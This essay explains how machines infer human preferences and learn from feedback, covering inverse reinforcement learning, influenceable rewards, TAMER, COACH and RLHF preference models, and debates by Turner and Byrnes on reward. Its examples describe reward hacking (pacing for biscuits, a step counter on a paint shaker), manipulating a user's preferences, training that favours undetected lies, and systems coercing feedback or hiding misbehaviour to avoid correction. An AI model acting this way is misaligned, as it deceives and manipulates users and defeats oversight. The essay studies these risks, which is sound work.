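| What the observer wants to recover | From a no-regret learner | From a converging Boltzmann learner |
|---|---|---|
| The best option | Possible | Conjectured |
| The probabilities of her choices | Impossible in general | Conjectured |
| The rewards themselves | Impossible in general | Possible |

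If the person is a no-regret learner, the observer can guess that her most recent choice is the best one. This means copying her choices one round late, so with rewards between 0 and 1, the observer's total regret in a repeated choice is at most 1 more than hers.

The impossibility proof uses a learner who always picks the same option. Suppose Leila orders curry every day and never tries soup. Curry might be worth 1 to her and soup 0, or both might be worth 0.5. She has no regret in either case, and the observer sees the same lunches. Its safest guess is 0.75 for curry and 0.25 for soup, which is wrong by 0.25 for each dish whichever case is true. Observing more lunches wouldn't reduce this error, and no method could guarantee a smaller one.

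The proof is correct, but this learner is either lucky or indifferent. If soup had been better, she would never have found out, and her regret would have kept growing. A learner who wants to do well whatever her tastes turn out to be has to try the soup, and she needs longer to rule out a dish that is nearly as good as the curry. In some common strategies, the number of times a learner tries an inferior option is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its shortfall. If Leila has soup 40 times and salad 10 times over a long period, salad is probably about twice as far behind curry as soup is. *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (2021) shows that an observer who knows how good the best option is can estimate the rewards of the others from a single record of choices by a natural class of exploring learners. Without that knowledge, the observer can still estimate how far each of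 the others falls short of the best. The impossibility result therefore shows that low regret alone guarantees very little, not that a real person's exploration is uninformative.

An observer may still recover only what the learner believes. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) considers an observer who doesn't know which no-regret strategy the learner is using. It aims to recover the learner's current beliefs about the rewards, because those beliefs drive her choices. If Leila has had three bad curries by chance, an observer can infer from her requests that she expects little from curry, but not that she is mistaken.

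### Why a Boltzmann learner reveals more

A Boltzmann learner never completely stops choosing any option, so the observer keeps getting evidence about all of them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove their guarantee for a simple method. The observer pools all her past choices, calculates how often she picked each option, and finds the rewards that would make a Boltzmann chooser pick them that often:

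R(a) = (1/β) × [ln p(a) − average of ln p over all options] + constant

Here p(a) is the share of her choices that went to option a. The constant fixes the total of the rewards, which we can't infer from her choices.

This is the same pooling that gave 0.47 instead of 1 for Leila. The estimate eventually approaches 1 because her exploratory lunches become a smaller share of the record. After 1,000 lunches at 73/27 on top of the first 100, the inferred difference is 0.89, and after 10,000 it is 0.98. The guarantee holds, but it is of limited use to an assistant that has to help her in her first year.

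The guarantee is also weaker for options she rarely picks. If she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of choosing salad on any day, there is about an 82% chance that she never chooses it in 200 lunches. The method then can't estimate the reward for salad, and the proof only covers errors after she has tried every option.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave open whether some method can meet specific limits on the error in the predicted choice probabilities. Meeting them would also limit the regret from picking the wrong option as best. The resulting question marks in the table are less serious for a single repeated choice, where the proven result already guarantees that the observer will eventually do well at finding the best option. For example, if every estimated reward for lunch is within 0.1 of the truth, the dish with the highest estimate can't be more than 0.2 worse than the real best. The conjectured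 limits would be better mainly because they don't get worse when some options are rarely chosen.

The assumption about the learner is harder to accept. As the researchers point out, the Boltzmann formula describes imperfect choosing, not exploration. Leila might try the salad because she knows nothing about it, whereas a Boltzmann learner chooses it only according to estimated reward. The observer must also know β, which must stay the same as Leila gets to know the menu. Finally, in the model a given dish always gives her the same reward, and the researchers don't yet know whether their results hold in a canteen where the cooking varies.

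### When the tastes themselves change

All these methods assume that the learner has a fixed reward function to discover, but many tastes change with experience. Suppose Leila dislikes her first ten olives, getting a reward of −1 from each, but enjoys later ones, getting a reward of 2 from each. An estimate that averages over the whole period won't match her preferences before or after the change.

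Leila's choices alone wouldn't show whether she had acquired a taste for olives or had always liked them and was slow to realise it. People face the same difficulty when they revise their beliefs about their own values. An assistant that only has to predict tomorrow's lunch doesn't need to know which is true. But Chan and colleagues' assistant sometimes orders dishes Leila hasn't asked for. This helps her discover her tastes if they are fixed, but if they grow with exposure, the assistant's orders also shape what she comes to like.

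*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a person whose reward function depends on their state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change that state. The same event can then be good according to one of the person's reward functions and bad according to another, so someone has to decide which one the system should serve.

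In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want to see them, so the first exposure has a reward of −100. That exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later one is worth +100 to him. A system that adds up Bob's rewards as he feels them at each moment gets −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, which makes converting him the best plan. The researchers also prove a more general result for simple cases with two possible reward functions and a one-way change between them. If the changed person can get a higher average reward than the original one, a system that looks far enough ahead will always bring about the change.

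Making the system short-sighted doesn't reliably solve the problem. Clickbait gets an immediate response and loses the user's trust only later, so a system that ignores the future will keep serving it. Sticking to what the person wanted at the start isn't safe either. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him one, even though the reward under his new preferences would be −10 per step.

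Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible objectives and find problems with all of them. These are five of them:

| Whose judgment counts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | The system converts Bob, because he enjoys the result |
| The person at the end | The system can ignore any objections he had along the way |
| The person at the start | The system makes Derek a poet, or keeps Bob a conspiracy theorist if he began as one |
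| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone develop beyond that, and may still push Derek into poetry |
| Every version of the person, each of whom must be at least as well off as with no system | Often the only acceptable plan is to do nothing |

The last objective would rule out introducing Leila to olives, because by her present tastes a year of eating them would only be unpleasant. Most people would find that too cautious.

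Changing the example can change which objective seems right. Suppose Bob hates exercise, and a system nags him into going to the gym until he loves it. If the rewards are the same as before, the mathematics is identical, but many people would now approve. Better inference can't resolve this, because even an observer who knew all of Bob's possible reward functions, and exactly what would move him from one to another, would still have to decide whose judgment should count.

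These examples show what a system could have reason to do, but not how often real systems do it. Tastes in food usually change slowly, so treating Leila's as fixed for a few weeks would probably do little harm. Carroll and colleagues also point out that people generally help each other acceptably without a theory of whose preferences count. A friend who thought Leila might come to like olives would probably tell her so and ask if she wanted to try them properly. The assistant could do the same. If she agreed, it would also know that she was eating her next ten olives as an experiment, and that it shouldn't count them as evidence that she likes olives.

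## What praise, ratings and comparisons tell a machine

Leila can also tell the assistant what she thinks of its choices. Suppose she presses the assistant's thumbs-up button after lunch on the day of her third olive. She may mean that she enjoyed the olive, that ordering it was a good decision even though it tasted horrible, or that it was better than the previous two. If the designers count every press as one point of reward, they have already assumed what she meant.

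Praise, blame, ratings and comparisons are all forms of evaluative feedback that one agent gives on another's behaviour. To learn from this feedback, a machine needs some idea of what people are trying to do when they give it.

### Biscuits as pay and biscuits as messages

When two-year-old Alex uses the toilet for the first time, his parents give him a hug and some candy. *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) uses this example to separate two hypotheses. If the candy is reinforcement, Alex should conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy. If it is communication, he should conclude that using the toilet must be right, because his parents gave him candy for it.

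Both hypotheses predict that Alex will use the toilet again, so a single action can't tell them apart. A series of steps can. Suppose a dog called Fido is three steps from the house, and his owner gives him a biscuit, worth 1 point, for each step towards it. With a discount rate of 0.9, walking straight in is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 ≈ 2.7, and then the task ends. But Fido could step forward for a biscuit, step back for nothing, and step forward again. This earns him a point every second step for ever:

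1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.3

A dog that takes each biscuit to mean "this way" will go in. If it only wants biscuits, it will never go in, and will follow a route that Ho and colleagues call a positive reward cycle.

An owner who expects her dog to maximise biscuits can prevent the cycle by taking away a point for each step back. A step forward followed by a step back is then worth only 1 − 0.9 = 0.1, and pacing for ever is worth about 0.5. She could also save the biscuits until he reaches the house. Potential-based shaping never creates such a cycle either. If people's feedback often creates these cycles, they probably don't assume that the dog is trying to maximise biscuits.

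### Training virtual dogs

Ho and colleagues tested this with a virtual yard of nine tiles. The dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up two tiles and right two tiles to the house. The other four tiles are garden, which it should avoid.

In the first experiment, 39 people watched 24 different dogs make one move each, covering every possible move. They responded on a scale from a mild electric shock (−1) to a few treats (+1), with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The researchers added up the responses to six moves that take a dog up the path, through the garden and back to where it started. The average total was +1.20, so a dog could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop.

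The researchers also asked whether people thought dogs hate scolding far more than they love praise, since this result would prove little if they did. Of the 39 people, 35 thought a dog would prefer two scoldings and four praises to nothing. After accounting for such answers, 36 people had given feedback containing at least one cycle. Another 80 people used either a scale with only physical outcomes, such as a tap or a biscuit, or a scale with only words. The numbers who produced cycles were almost the same, at 36 of 40 and 35 of 40 respectively.

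The second set of experiments tested whether people reward the early steps only until the dog gets the idea. In it, 37 people trained a single dog over eight "days". The researchers had programmed the dog to improve regardless of the feedback it got, to perform perfectly on days six and seven, and to walk the six-move circle on day eight. People still gave the circle a total of +0.67 on average. Ho, Littman and colleagues reported in an earlier paper on this experiment, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, that 24 of the 37 people gave it a positive total. When another 41 people saw seven perfect days before the circle, the average fell to +0.19, which could easily have been chance. They still rewarded the correct steps along the path, but less than before.

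In the third set, 540 people trained programs that really did learn from them. Some of the programs maximised reward. Others used Bayes' rule to work out what the trainer wanted:

P(target | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target) × P(target)

The program infers a full set of instructions, with one move for each of the eight tiles outside the house. There are 2,592 such sets, and one version of the program began by treating them all as equally likely. Suppose it has narrowed them down to two, which differ only in whether to turn right or down at the corner. Suppose also that it assumes 90% of correct moves and 10% of wrong ones will be praised. If it turns right and is praised, the probability that right is correct rises from 50% to 90%. A second praise raises it to about 99%. Further praise raises it slightly more, but the program has no incentive to return to the corner to collect praise.

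People kept all the programs on the path, but they were much better at getting the Bayesian ones into the house. The reward-maximising programs often stayed outside and collected praise. Their trainers had ten days to notice this, yet they didn't cut the rewards for steps along the path any more than the other trainers did. In general, the better a program was at maximising reward, the worse it learned the task. The results were similar when the learner was a four-year-old boy and the feedback was only praise and scolding.

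In simulations, every kind of program, including the reward-maximising ones, learned the whole route from an artificial trainer that mildly punished them for stepping backwards or into the garden and rewarded them only for arriving.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that people plan their feedback as incentives, but weaker evidence about what people do instead. In the first experiment, the feedback of 15 people closely matched the rule "reward correct moves and punish wrong ones". But 16 others rewarded almost any move onto the path, even one away from the house, which would mislead a program that treated praise as a sign of a correct move. Some people may also have meant to create incentives and failed to see how the dog was exploiting them. And real dogs have other motives: they might get bored of pacing, or want to lie down indoors.

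### What a message depends on

*Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017) argues that learners do better if they treat feedback as information. In its example, a mentor praises a student called Allen for writing short, clear sentences, which Allen doesn't care for at first. After Allen graduates, his mentor stops reading his work, but he goes on writing this way and now finds it satisfying. If he had written short sentences only to get praise, he should have stopped. But Allen, like the simulated agents whose caregiver left, could have an internal reward that outlasted the praise, so his case doesn't show that he treated the praise as information.

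Messages are harder to use than points because they have to be interpreted in context. Ho and colleagues' 2019 paper describes research by Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others on how people interpret praise and criticism. When people think a teacher doesn't know their ability, they take praise as a good sign and criticism as a bad one. When they think the teacher does know it, this can reverse, presumably because praise for an ordinary performance suggests low expectations. Leila's thumbs-up could likewise mean "good" or "good, for you", and a program that records only the click can't distinguish the two.

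Punishment may work in a similar way. *Punishment* reports four experiments in which people expected a punishment that sent a message but left the offender no worse off to be as effective as one that left the offender worse off. They also expected offenders to learn more when the message was easier to understand. Offenders might respond differently from what people expected.

### Three ways to read the same signal

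Early attempts to train machines with rewards from people often went badly. *Social is special* describes machines that unlearned what their trainers had taught them or picked up behaviour that nobody intended. Two later methods, TAMER and COACH, dealt with these problems by changing how the machine interprets feedback.

TAMER, which Bradley Knox and Peter Stone introduced in 2009, treats feedback as a judgment of the action the machine has just taken. The machine learns to predict the feedback for each action and picks the action with the highest predicted feedback, without adding up the praise it might get later. A TAMER version of Fido would go into the house, as long as his owner rewards the step through the door more than a step back.

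COACH, which James MacGlashan and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats feedback as a comparison with the learner's current behaviour. The formal name for this comparison is the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q is the return from taking action a in state s and then carrying on as usual, and V is the return from carrying on as usual from s. Suppose turning right at the corner is worth 10 to Fido and turning down is worth 4. If he turns right half the time, V is 7, so turning right has an advantage (Q − V) of 3. If he turns right nine times out of ten, V is 9.4 and the advantage is 0.6. If he always turns right, V is 10 and the advantage is 0.

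If people based their feedback only on how an action compared with the learner's current behaviour, their praise would disappear once the learner had mastered a task. In the dog experiments, praise only shrank. After seven days of perfect performance, people still gave correct steps along the path about 0.4 on a scale with a maximum of 1. So neither a fixed judgment nor a pure comparison fits their feedback.

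| How the program reads a biscuit | What it means | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximisation | A point to collect | Fido paces up and down outside the house |
| TAMER | That was a good action | If his owner rewards every step on the path, Fido can't tell forwards from backwards |
| COACH | That was better than what you usually do | If his owner keeps rewarding familiar steps, they look like improvements |

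TAMER and COACH were designed for people who watch a machine and respond as it acts. Chatbot developers now rely mainly on comparisons between finished answers, which they use to train a reward model or to adjust the chatbot directly.

### Learning rewards from comparisons

Most reward models rest on a formula that Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised in 2017. They showed people pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and asked which was better. As Marklund and colleagues explain, the method assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip:

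P(clip 1 preferred) = σ(total reward in clip 1 − total reward in clip 2)

This is the S-shaped formula for comparing two chatbot answers, with totals in place of single scores. The reward model learns the rewards from people's choices. It starts with guesses and adjusts them to make those choices more probable, by reducing a penalty of −ln P for each choice. If it gives the clips totals of 3 and 2, it predicts that people will prefer the first 73% of the time. The penalty is 0.31 if the person prefers the first clip and 1.31 if they prefer the second. A model with no information about people's preferences would give each clip a 50% chance and get a penalty of 0.69 every time.

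Even if the formula is right, the comparisons can't settle some important things about the rewards. Adding 2 points to every step raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so people's choices between them can't rule out the kind of shift that would keep a man walking for ever instead of going home.

*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes another problem, which arises when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose a delivery van can take the main road, for 0 points, or a short cut that loses 10 points half the time and wins points the other half. If a win is worth 11 points, the short cut averages 0.5 and the van should take it, but if a win is worth 9, the short cut averages −0.5 and the van should take the main road. In both cases, someone who compares clips of the van's trips by their points ranks a win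 above the main road and the main road above a loss. If they never make mistakes, even unlimited comparisons won't show which route they would want the van to take.

### Judging the driving

Knox and colleagues doubt that people compare clips by their total reward. They describe one clip of a car speeding towards a brick wall and another of a car that scrapes a wall but narrowly avoids crashing into it. The first clip has the higher total because the crash hasn't happened yet, but most people would prefer the second.

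They propose that people judge clips by regret, which here means how far the decisions in a clip fall short of the best possible ones. If actions have predictable results, the formula is

regret = V*(start) − [total reward in the clip + V*(end)]

where V* is the return from making the best decisions from that point on. Suppose a van loses 1 point for each move until it reaches its destination. In one clip it makes two moves towards the destination, and in another it makes two moves away. Both clips have a total of −2. But the van that drove away will also need two extra moves to get back, so its regret is 4, while the other van's is 0. The probability of preferring the clip with less regret is σ(4 − 0), or about 98%. If people compared only totals, it would be 50%.

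Knox and colleagues tested which formula describes people better by teaching online volunteers a delivery game on a grid of 100 squares. Reaching the destination earned $50, hitting a sheep lost $50, and most moves cost a dollar or two. After playing the game, the volunteers compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. The researchers excluded people who did badly on a test of the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to missing it, which left 1,812 comparisons from 50 people.

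The average penalty was 0.57 for the regret formula, 0.62 for totals and 0.69 for guessing, which roughly corresponds to giving people's actual choices probabilities of 57%, 54% and 50%. The regret formula clearly describes the choices better than totals do, but it still doesn't explain most of what made people choose one clip over another. Even among pairs with the same difference in total reward, people tended to prefer the clip that left the van in a better position relative to its start.

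Regret also made learning more efficient, producing near-perfect driving more often than totals did when there were fewer than about 100 comparisons. Both formulas always produced near-perfect driving with 180 or more. The researchers had even chosen some of the clips to help the method based on totals, which would otherwise have driven worse than a van moving at random.

The volunteers were judging a game whose rewards the researchers had just taught them, so the experiment doesn't show that people judge chatbots by regret. The formula also assumes that people can recognise the best decision, which is plausible in a game with a van and a sheep but much less so for medical advice.

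### When a reward model learns something else

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) shows that if people judge by regret, a standard reward model learns the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage compares each action with the best available one, so the best action in any situation gets 0 and any worse action gets a negative number.

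This mistake does no harm if the model learns those numbers exactly. A van that treats them as rewards can get a total of 0 by always choosing the best action, and any other choice lowers the total. So it drives just as its trainers would want. It also learns faster than it would from the true rewards, because it gets information about each move immediately instead of waiting for the result.

The pianist rehearsed forever because the system rewarded her just for being in a promising situation. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the situation in which she takes it, so she would get a negative score for rehearsing for another day when she could have performed.

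A real reward model only approximates the advantages, and comparisons between clips of equal length can't correct an error that is the same at every step. In the van example, a move towards the destination has an advantage of 0, and a move away has an advantage of −2. If the model's numbers are all 1.2 too high, these moves earn 1.2 and −0.8, or 0.4 together. Without discounting, the van can then collect an unlimited total by repeating the two moves and never arriving. If the numbers are too low, the van can earn more by ending the task early, which is harmful if the task is meant to continue.

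One way to avoid this is to choose the action with the highest number in each situation and never add the numbers up, much as TAMER does. Knox and colleagues compared this with the usual approach in 1,080 simulated runs. The results differed in only 75, and in 73 of those the better approach was the one predicted by whether the van could raise its total by going in circles. Including clips that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of 0 for each extra step, brought the numbers closer to their correct level but didn't remove the problem.

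Knox and colleagues think this explains why training chatbots on comparisons has worked so well. Developers usually treat each answer as a complete task and train the chatbot to produce the answer with the highest score. If a score is really an advantage, this is the right way to use it.

Problems could arise if developers started adding up scores over a whole conversation. Suppose a man asks how much tax he owes, and the chatbot asks whether he is self-employed. A rater may well prefer this to a quick guess, because it will lead to a better answer. But if the scoring model's scores are all slightly too high, the chatbot can get a higher total by asking another question than by finishing. It would then have the same problem as Fido and keep asking the man questions instead of answering his.

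### Raters who teach

Researchers can change how people compare clips instead of changing the formula. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to get people to judge clips by either total reward or regret. Showing people each clip's total or regret worked well, but researchers can do this only when they already know the rewards. Training people to use one of the formulas also worked well, but on a new task, one of the two trained groups no longer followed its formula, perhaps because the work was too tiring. Changing only the wording of the question had a reliable effect in some cases but not others.

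The researchers wanted to change how people express their preferences without changing the preferences themselves. In a game with known rewards, they can check whether a new question produces more accurate answers. Nobody can check this for what Leila really wants from an assistant, so a question that makes her answers fit a formula better might make them more uniform without making them more accurate.

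People also change their answers when they know a machine will learn from them. In experiments by Lauren Treiman and colleagues (2024), people accepted or rejected another player's proposal for splitting some money. If they rejected it, neither player got anything. People who thought their decisions would train an AI system rejected more unfair offers, even when they wouldn't benefit from the training. Someone who would normally accept £2 out of £10 may refuse it to teach the machine the split is unfair.

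This is what we would expect from the dog experiments, since people use feedback to send messages. A system that treats every choice as a sign of what the person wants for themselves might wrongly conclude that someone who refuses £2 would rather have nothing. But the refusal is not necessarily a worse guide to their values than their usual choice, since they may care a great deal about fairness and normally take the £2 because they need it.

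Instructions to raters also leave room for interpretation. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Buyl and colleagues, which found that raters have wide discretion in applying principles such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and often reach different judgments. They also cite 2026 work by D'Alonzo and colleagues to support treating ratings as survey answers, which depend partly on the questions. A developer who took this view could ask some raters "Which answer do you prefer?" and others "Which answer should a chatbot give?" If the results differed, the developer would have to decide which question to base the chatbot's training on.

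### Signals from the brain and body

Some researchers have tried to read feedback from the body, because a person can't easily use a heartbeat to send a message. Andres Salazar-Gomez and colleagues (2017) recorded the brain activity of people watching a robot choose between two options. They looked for error-related potentials, brief changes in electrical activity on the scalp after an unexpected mistake. When the computer detected one, the robot switched its choice. The computer sometimes misread the signal, and the robot's wrong response could then produce a second error-related potential. Using this second signal greatly improved the computer's ability to recognise errors.

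Daniel McDuff and Ashish Kapoor (2019) measured changes in people's pulse while they drove in a simulator. They trained a program to predict these changes from what the driver could see, and used the predictions as an extra reward for a simulated car. The car learned faster and had fewer collisions during training with this extra reward than without it.

Both studies used tasks in which the signal's meaning was fairly clear. The robot had only two options, so an error signal meant that it should pick the other one. In a car, a sudden change in a driver's pulse often means danger. In other tasks, the same signals could easily mislead. An error-related potential depends on what a person expects, so a robot's clever new way of doing a job might trigger one, while a mistake the person had come to expect might not. A person's pulse can also race from delight as well as fear.

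These signals also arrive before a person has had time to reconsider. If the assistant ordered Leila snails, a sensor might detect alarm before she had decided whether she was glad to try them. The assistant should ask her about the snails before deciding not to order them again.

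## What human value formation suggests for training AI

Once the developers of Leila's assistant have decided how to read her clicks, training it on them might produce an assistant that cares whether she enjoys her lunch, or one that cares whether she clicks. Ben's case looks encouraging because biscuits helped to train him, yet he came to care about Carla. Some researchers think AI systems could come to care about things in the world in much the same way. Others think people do so only because of features of the human brain that no AI system has.

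### A lifetime and a training run

The table compares a person with a language-model agent, a chatbot-like system that can also use tools and carry out long tasks.

| | A human lifetime | A current language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Source of reward | Innate drives, such as hunger, pain and the wish for approval | Programs that check answers, reward models, and other AI systems acting as judges |
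| Learning before the first reward | Evolution has shaped the brain, but the baby knows almost nothing about the world | The model has learned to predict an enormous amount of human writing |
| Amount of feedback | Many small rewards a day, for decades | Often one score for a whole answer or task, over a great many attempts |
| Credit assignment | Crude at first, and apparently better with age | Often the same credit for every step of an attempt |
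| Social setting | Years among the same people, who remember what the child did | Set tasks under a grader, with few lasting relationships |
| Learning in use | Never stops | Mostly stops at release, apart from what the model can keep in notes or a conversation |

*Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) describes a small training run of the kind in the right-hand column. A model answers a factual question or says "I don't know". An answer scores 1 point if a grader accepts it and 0 if not, while "I don't know" scores 0.5. If the grader accepts the model's answers with probability p, answering scores p points on average, which is better than "I don't know" only when p is above one half. Training lasts 120 steps and uses 750 questions, with a penalty that keeps the model close to its original state. Some graders are language models without an answer key. If such a grader wrongly accepts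 Sydney as the capital of Australia and rejects Canberra, the model scores higher by saying Sydney.

Human credit assignment may be just as rough. *Shard theory* guesses that a baby's brain strengthens whatever it started doing in the 30 seconds before a reward. A baby who gets a lollipop would become more likely to reach for red discs, but also to scream, if screaming had brought the lollipop within reach. The essay acknowledges that it can't explain why adults get better at learning from their mistakes, sometimes years after making them.

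Differences in prior learning probably weaken the analogy most. A child loves biscuits and friends long before anyone tells her about dopamine, while a language model has read about rewards and graders before it receives its first reward. The model has also learned behaviour in a way that people don't. Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, points out that when the next letter in a text is "a", the model learns to produce an "a" itself. A girl who watches someone skateboard doesn't automatically copy him, but is more likely to try it if she admires him and less likely if she despises him.

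A chatbot can therefore write kindly because people do, even if no reward has made kindness attractive to it. Byrnes sees this as a reason for some optimism about today's chatbots. It also means that we can learn little from their good behaviour about what reward would do to a system that hadn't learned to imitate people.

### Reward as a cause of motives

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that reward shapes an agent's motives but need not become its goal. He imagines someone who goes out for pizza with friends. The taste produces reward, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "my friends will be fun to see" and "the pizza shop is close". If the person wasn't thinking about reward, credit assignment has no thought about reward to strengthen. If they had gone out thinking about activating their reward circuits, they would become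 a little more likely to seek reward next time.

The same could happen with a robot whose trainer presses a button each time it puts rubbish in the bin. The button strengthens whatever made the robot recognise the rubbish and pick it up. Later, the robot may work out what the button does and consider pressing it. But pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and it would then clear up less rubbish, so its present motives should lead it to leave the button alone. Turner thinks most people don't seek out the most rewarding drugs for the same reason. They care about their dogs or families, for example, and can see that addiction would make them worse at looking after them.

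Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward alone to an unrewarded version of something that usually brings reward, such as pizza. He rejects a common argument that training will produce such agents, which is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, so the ones that survive must want reward. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet few people want as many descendants as possible. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes with it. If a robot gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects for reaching the goal and for reaching red objects as well as for getting reward.

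The second argument relies on proofs that certain algorithms always find the policy with the highest return. Suppose a drug on the other side of the world has a reward of 1,000 and is 100 steps away. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the drug is worth about 366 now, so someone who learned by such an algorithm would set off to get it at once unless they had a plan worth more. The proofs generally require the learner to try everything, including the drug. Turner replies that sensible agents in the real world don't explore like this, so the proofs don't apply to them.

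*Shard theory* suggests that if training gave an AI system even a few human values alongside many strange ones, the system would compromise between them as it became more intelligent, and so would still serve some human interests. This is the most speculative part of the optimistic case, because the strange values might override the human ones.

### When agents do aim at reward

Evidence from people doesn't entirely support Turner's view. He accepts that some people strongly value reward itself and that many value it weakly. In a footnote, he guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than eat the pizza without the pleasure. This is close to the choice he uses to define a reward optimiser. He can answer that pleasure may not be the brain's training signal, and that pizza is an unusually favourable case for pleasure; Ben,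 for example, probably wouldn't swap Carla for the feeling of having a friend.

The type of learning also matters. In 2023, Turner added a note limiting his essay to model-free methods that adjust the policy directly. An agent that predicts the reward from each plan and picks the highest is aiming at predicted reward by design. *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disputed Turner's claim, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even a model-free method could produce a network that has learned to plan, and we couldn't tell what the network was planning for just from knowing that the method was model-free.

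Turner himself raises a third difficulty, which applies to language models in particular. If a model trains on 1,000 different tasks, wanting a tidy room might help with one of them, but working out what the grader will check helps with all 1,000. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for doing the tasks. That is true, but of these motives, only the one aimed at the grader is practised on every task. He also expected thoughts about reward to develop late, after an agent had learned to care about other things, and acknowledged that he hadn't yet analysed what would change if training began with a language model. A model that already knows what graders are is less likely to develop in that order.

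De Font Reaulx describes a similar tension in theories of human reward. To train a brain, a reward must be simple enough for an innate signal to supply, but theorists also want it to be what a person is ultimately trying to achieve. Turner in effect drops the second requirement. An AI system trained his way might pursue something other than reward, but his argument doesn't guarantee that this would be what the trainer wanted.

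### The choice of reward function

Byrnes also thinks that agents can end up with goals other than reward, but he finds this less comforting. His reply to *The Era of Experience* uses the same example of people who avoid addictive drugs. Their reward function would score the drug highly, but they avoid it because their value function gives the plan of taking it a low score. Some people with alcoholism even take disulfiram, a medicine that makes drinking unpleasant, which amounts to editing their own reward function. This is admirable from the person's point of view, but a programmer who had written that reward function would see an agent that overruled it and then rewrote it.

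In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes argues that developers should give far more attention to the reward function. If a program becomes brilliant at a board game by getting +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the same training with the two numbers swapped would make it brilliant at losing. Rewards for good conduct are harder to write. Byrnes notes that a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught. Suppose every lie earns an AI system 2 extra points, and it loses 10 points if the grader detects the lie. Lying then raises its average score whenever the chance of detection is below 20%, so training discourages clumsy lies and encourages skilful ones.

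Byrnes calls a reward function "behaviourist" if it depends only on an agent's visible actions and the state of the world. He thinks nearly all reward functions in AI research are behaviourist, whereas the sympathy and approval rewards he attributes to people also depend on their thoughts. *Reward Function Design* (2025) illustrates the difference with a supernatural being who offers someone a button. Pressing it would destroy a distant planet of happy aliens and get the person's spouse a small bubble tea, and nobody would ever know. Most people would refuse, and Byrnes thinks this is partly because the thought of the aliens suffering hurts immediately. An AI system with a behaviourist reward function would lose no reward by pressing the button.

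Why compassion lasts is a puzzle, since people have plenty of chances to learn that neglecting someone far away has no consequences for them. Byrnes suggests that a circuit in the brain learns to recognise people only when a person is present. At other times it keeps making predictions but stops updating them. The simulated agents that kept their good habits after their caregiver left worked in much the same way.

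*6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025) explains why Byrnes expects future AI agents to lack anything like human approval reward. Developers would have to put it into the code deliberately, and nobody knows how to. Even a good copy might not work, because an AI system doesn't grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people. Byrnes predicts that if a trainer secretly rewarded a robot for following rules, the robot would learn to want people to notice it following them, rather than to take pride in the rules.

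He is much less sure about language models. They imitate people who have approval reward, so they act to some extent as if they had it too, and he says he can't tell whether this will last as they become more powerful. He is most confident in his predictions about a future kind of AI that learns mainly from its own experience. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) distinguishes such systems from current language models by their capacity for open-ended learning on their own.

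### Step counts and Spanish exams

In their 2025 chapter *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver and Richard Sutton propose taking rewards from measurements of the world instead of from human ratings. If a user asked for help getting fit, the reward could combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps walked. If she wanted to learn Spanish, it could be her exam results. The user would also say how satisfied she was, and a second learning process would use her answers to adjust how the reward combined the measurements.

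Byrnes objects that an AI system could earn these rewards in ways nobody wants. It could attach the user's step counter to a paint shaker, or bribe the Spanish examiner. Adjusting the mixture doesn't necessarily help. Suppose Leila's fitness reward is

r = w × (thousands of steps) + (hours of sleep)

and w starts at 0.5. If she walks 10,000 steps and sleeps for eight hours, the assistant gets 13. If the shaker records 50,000 steps while she sleeps for eight hours, it gets 33. Leila complains, and the second process lowers w to 0.1. Walking now earns 9 and the shaker earns 13. The shaker wins for any w above 0, and at w = 0 the assistant has no reason to get her walking at all. Byrnes compares the set of possible mixtures to a snake pit, where a clever method of choosing between the snakes is not much use.

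Silver suggested in a podcast that human feedback would catch such problems. A system making too many paperclips would notice that people were distressed and change course. Byrnes replies that the system could also force people to give good feedback, or alter them so that they showed less distress. Today, developers can notice such misbehaviour, switch the system off and write a better reward. Byrnes accepts that this will keep working for some time, but expects it to fail once a system can plan well enough to foresee the correction and hide what it is doing. Rewarding only short-term results would reduce the danger but also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

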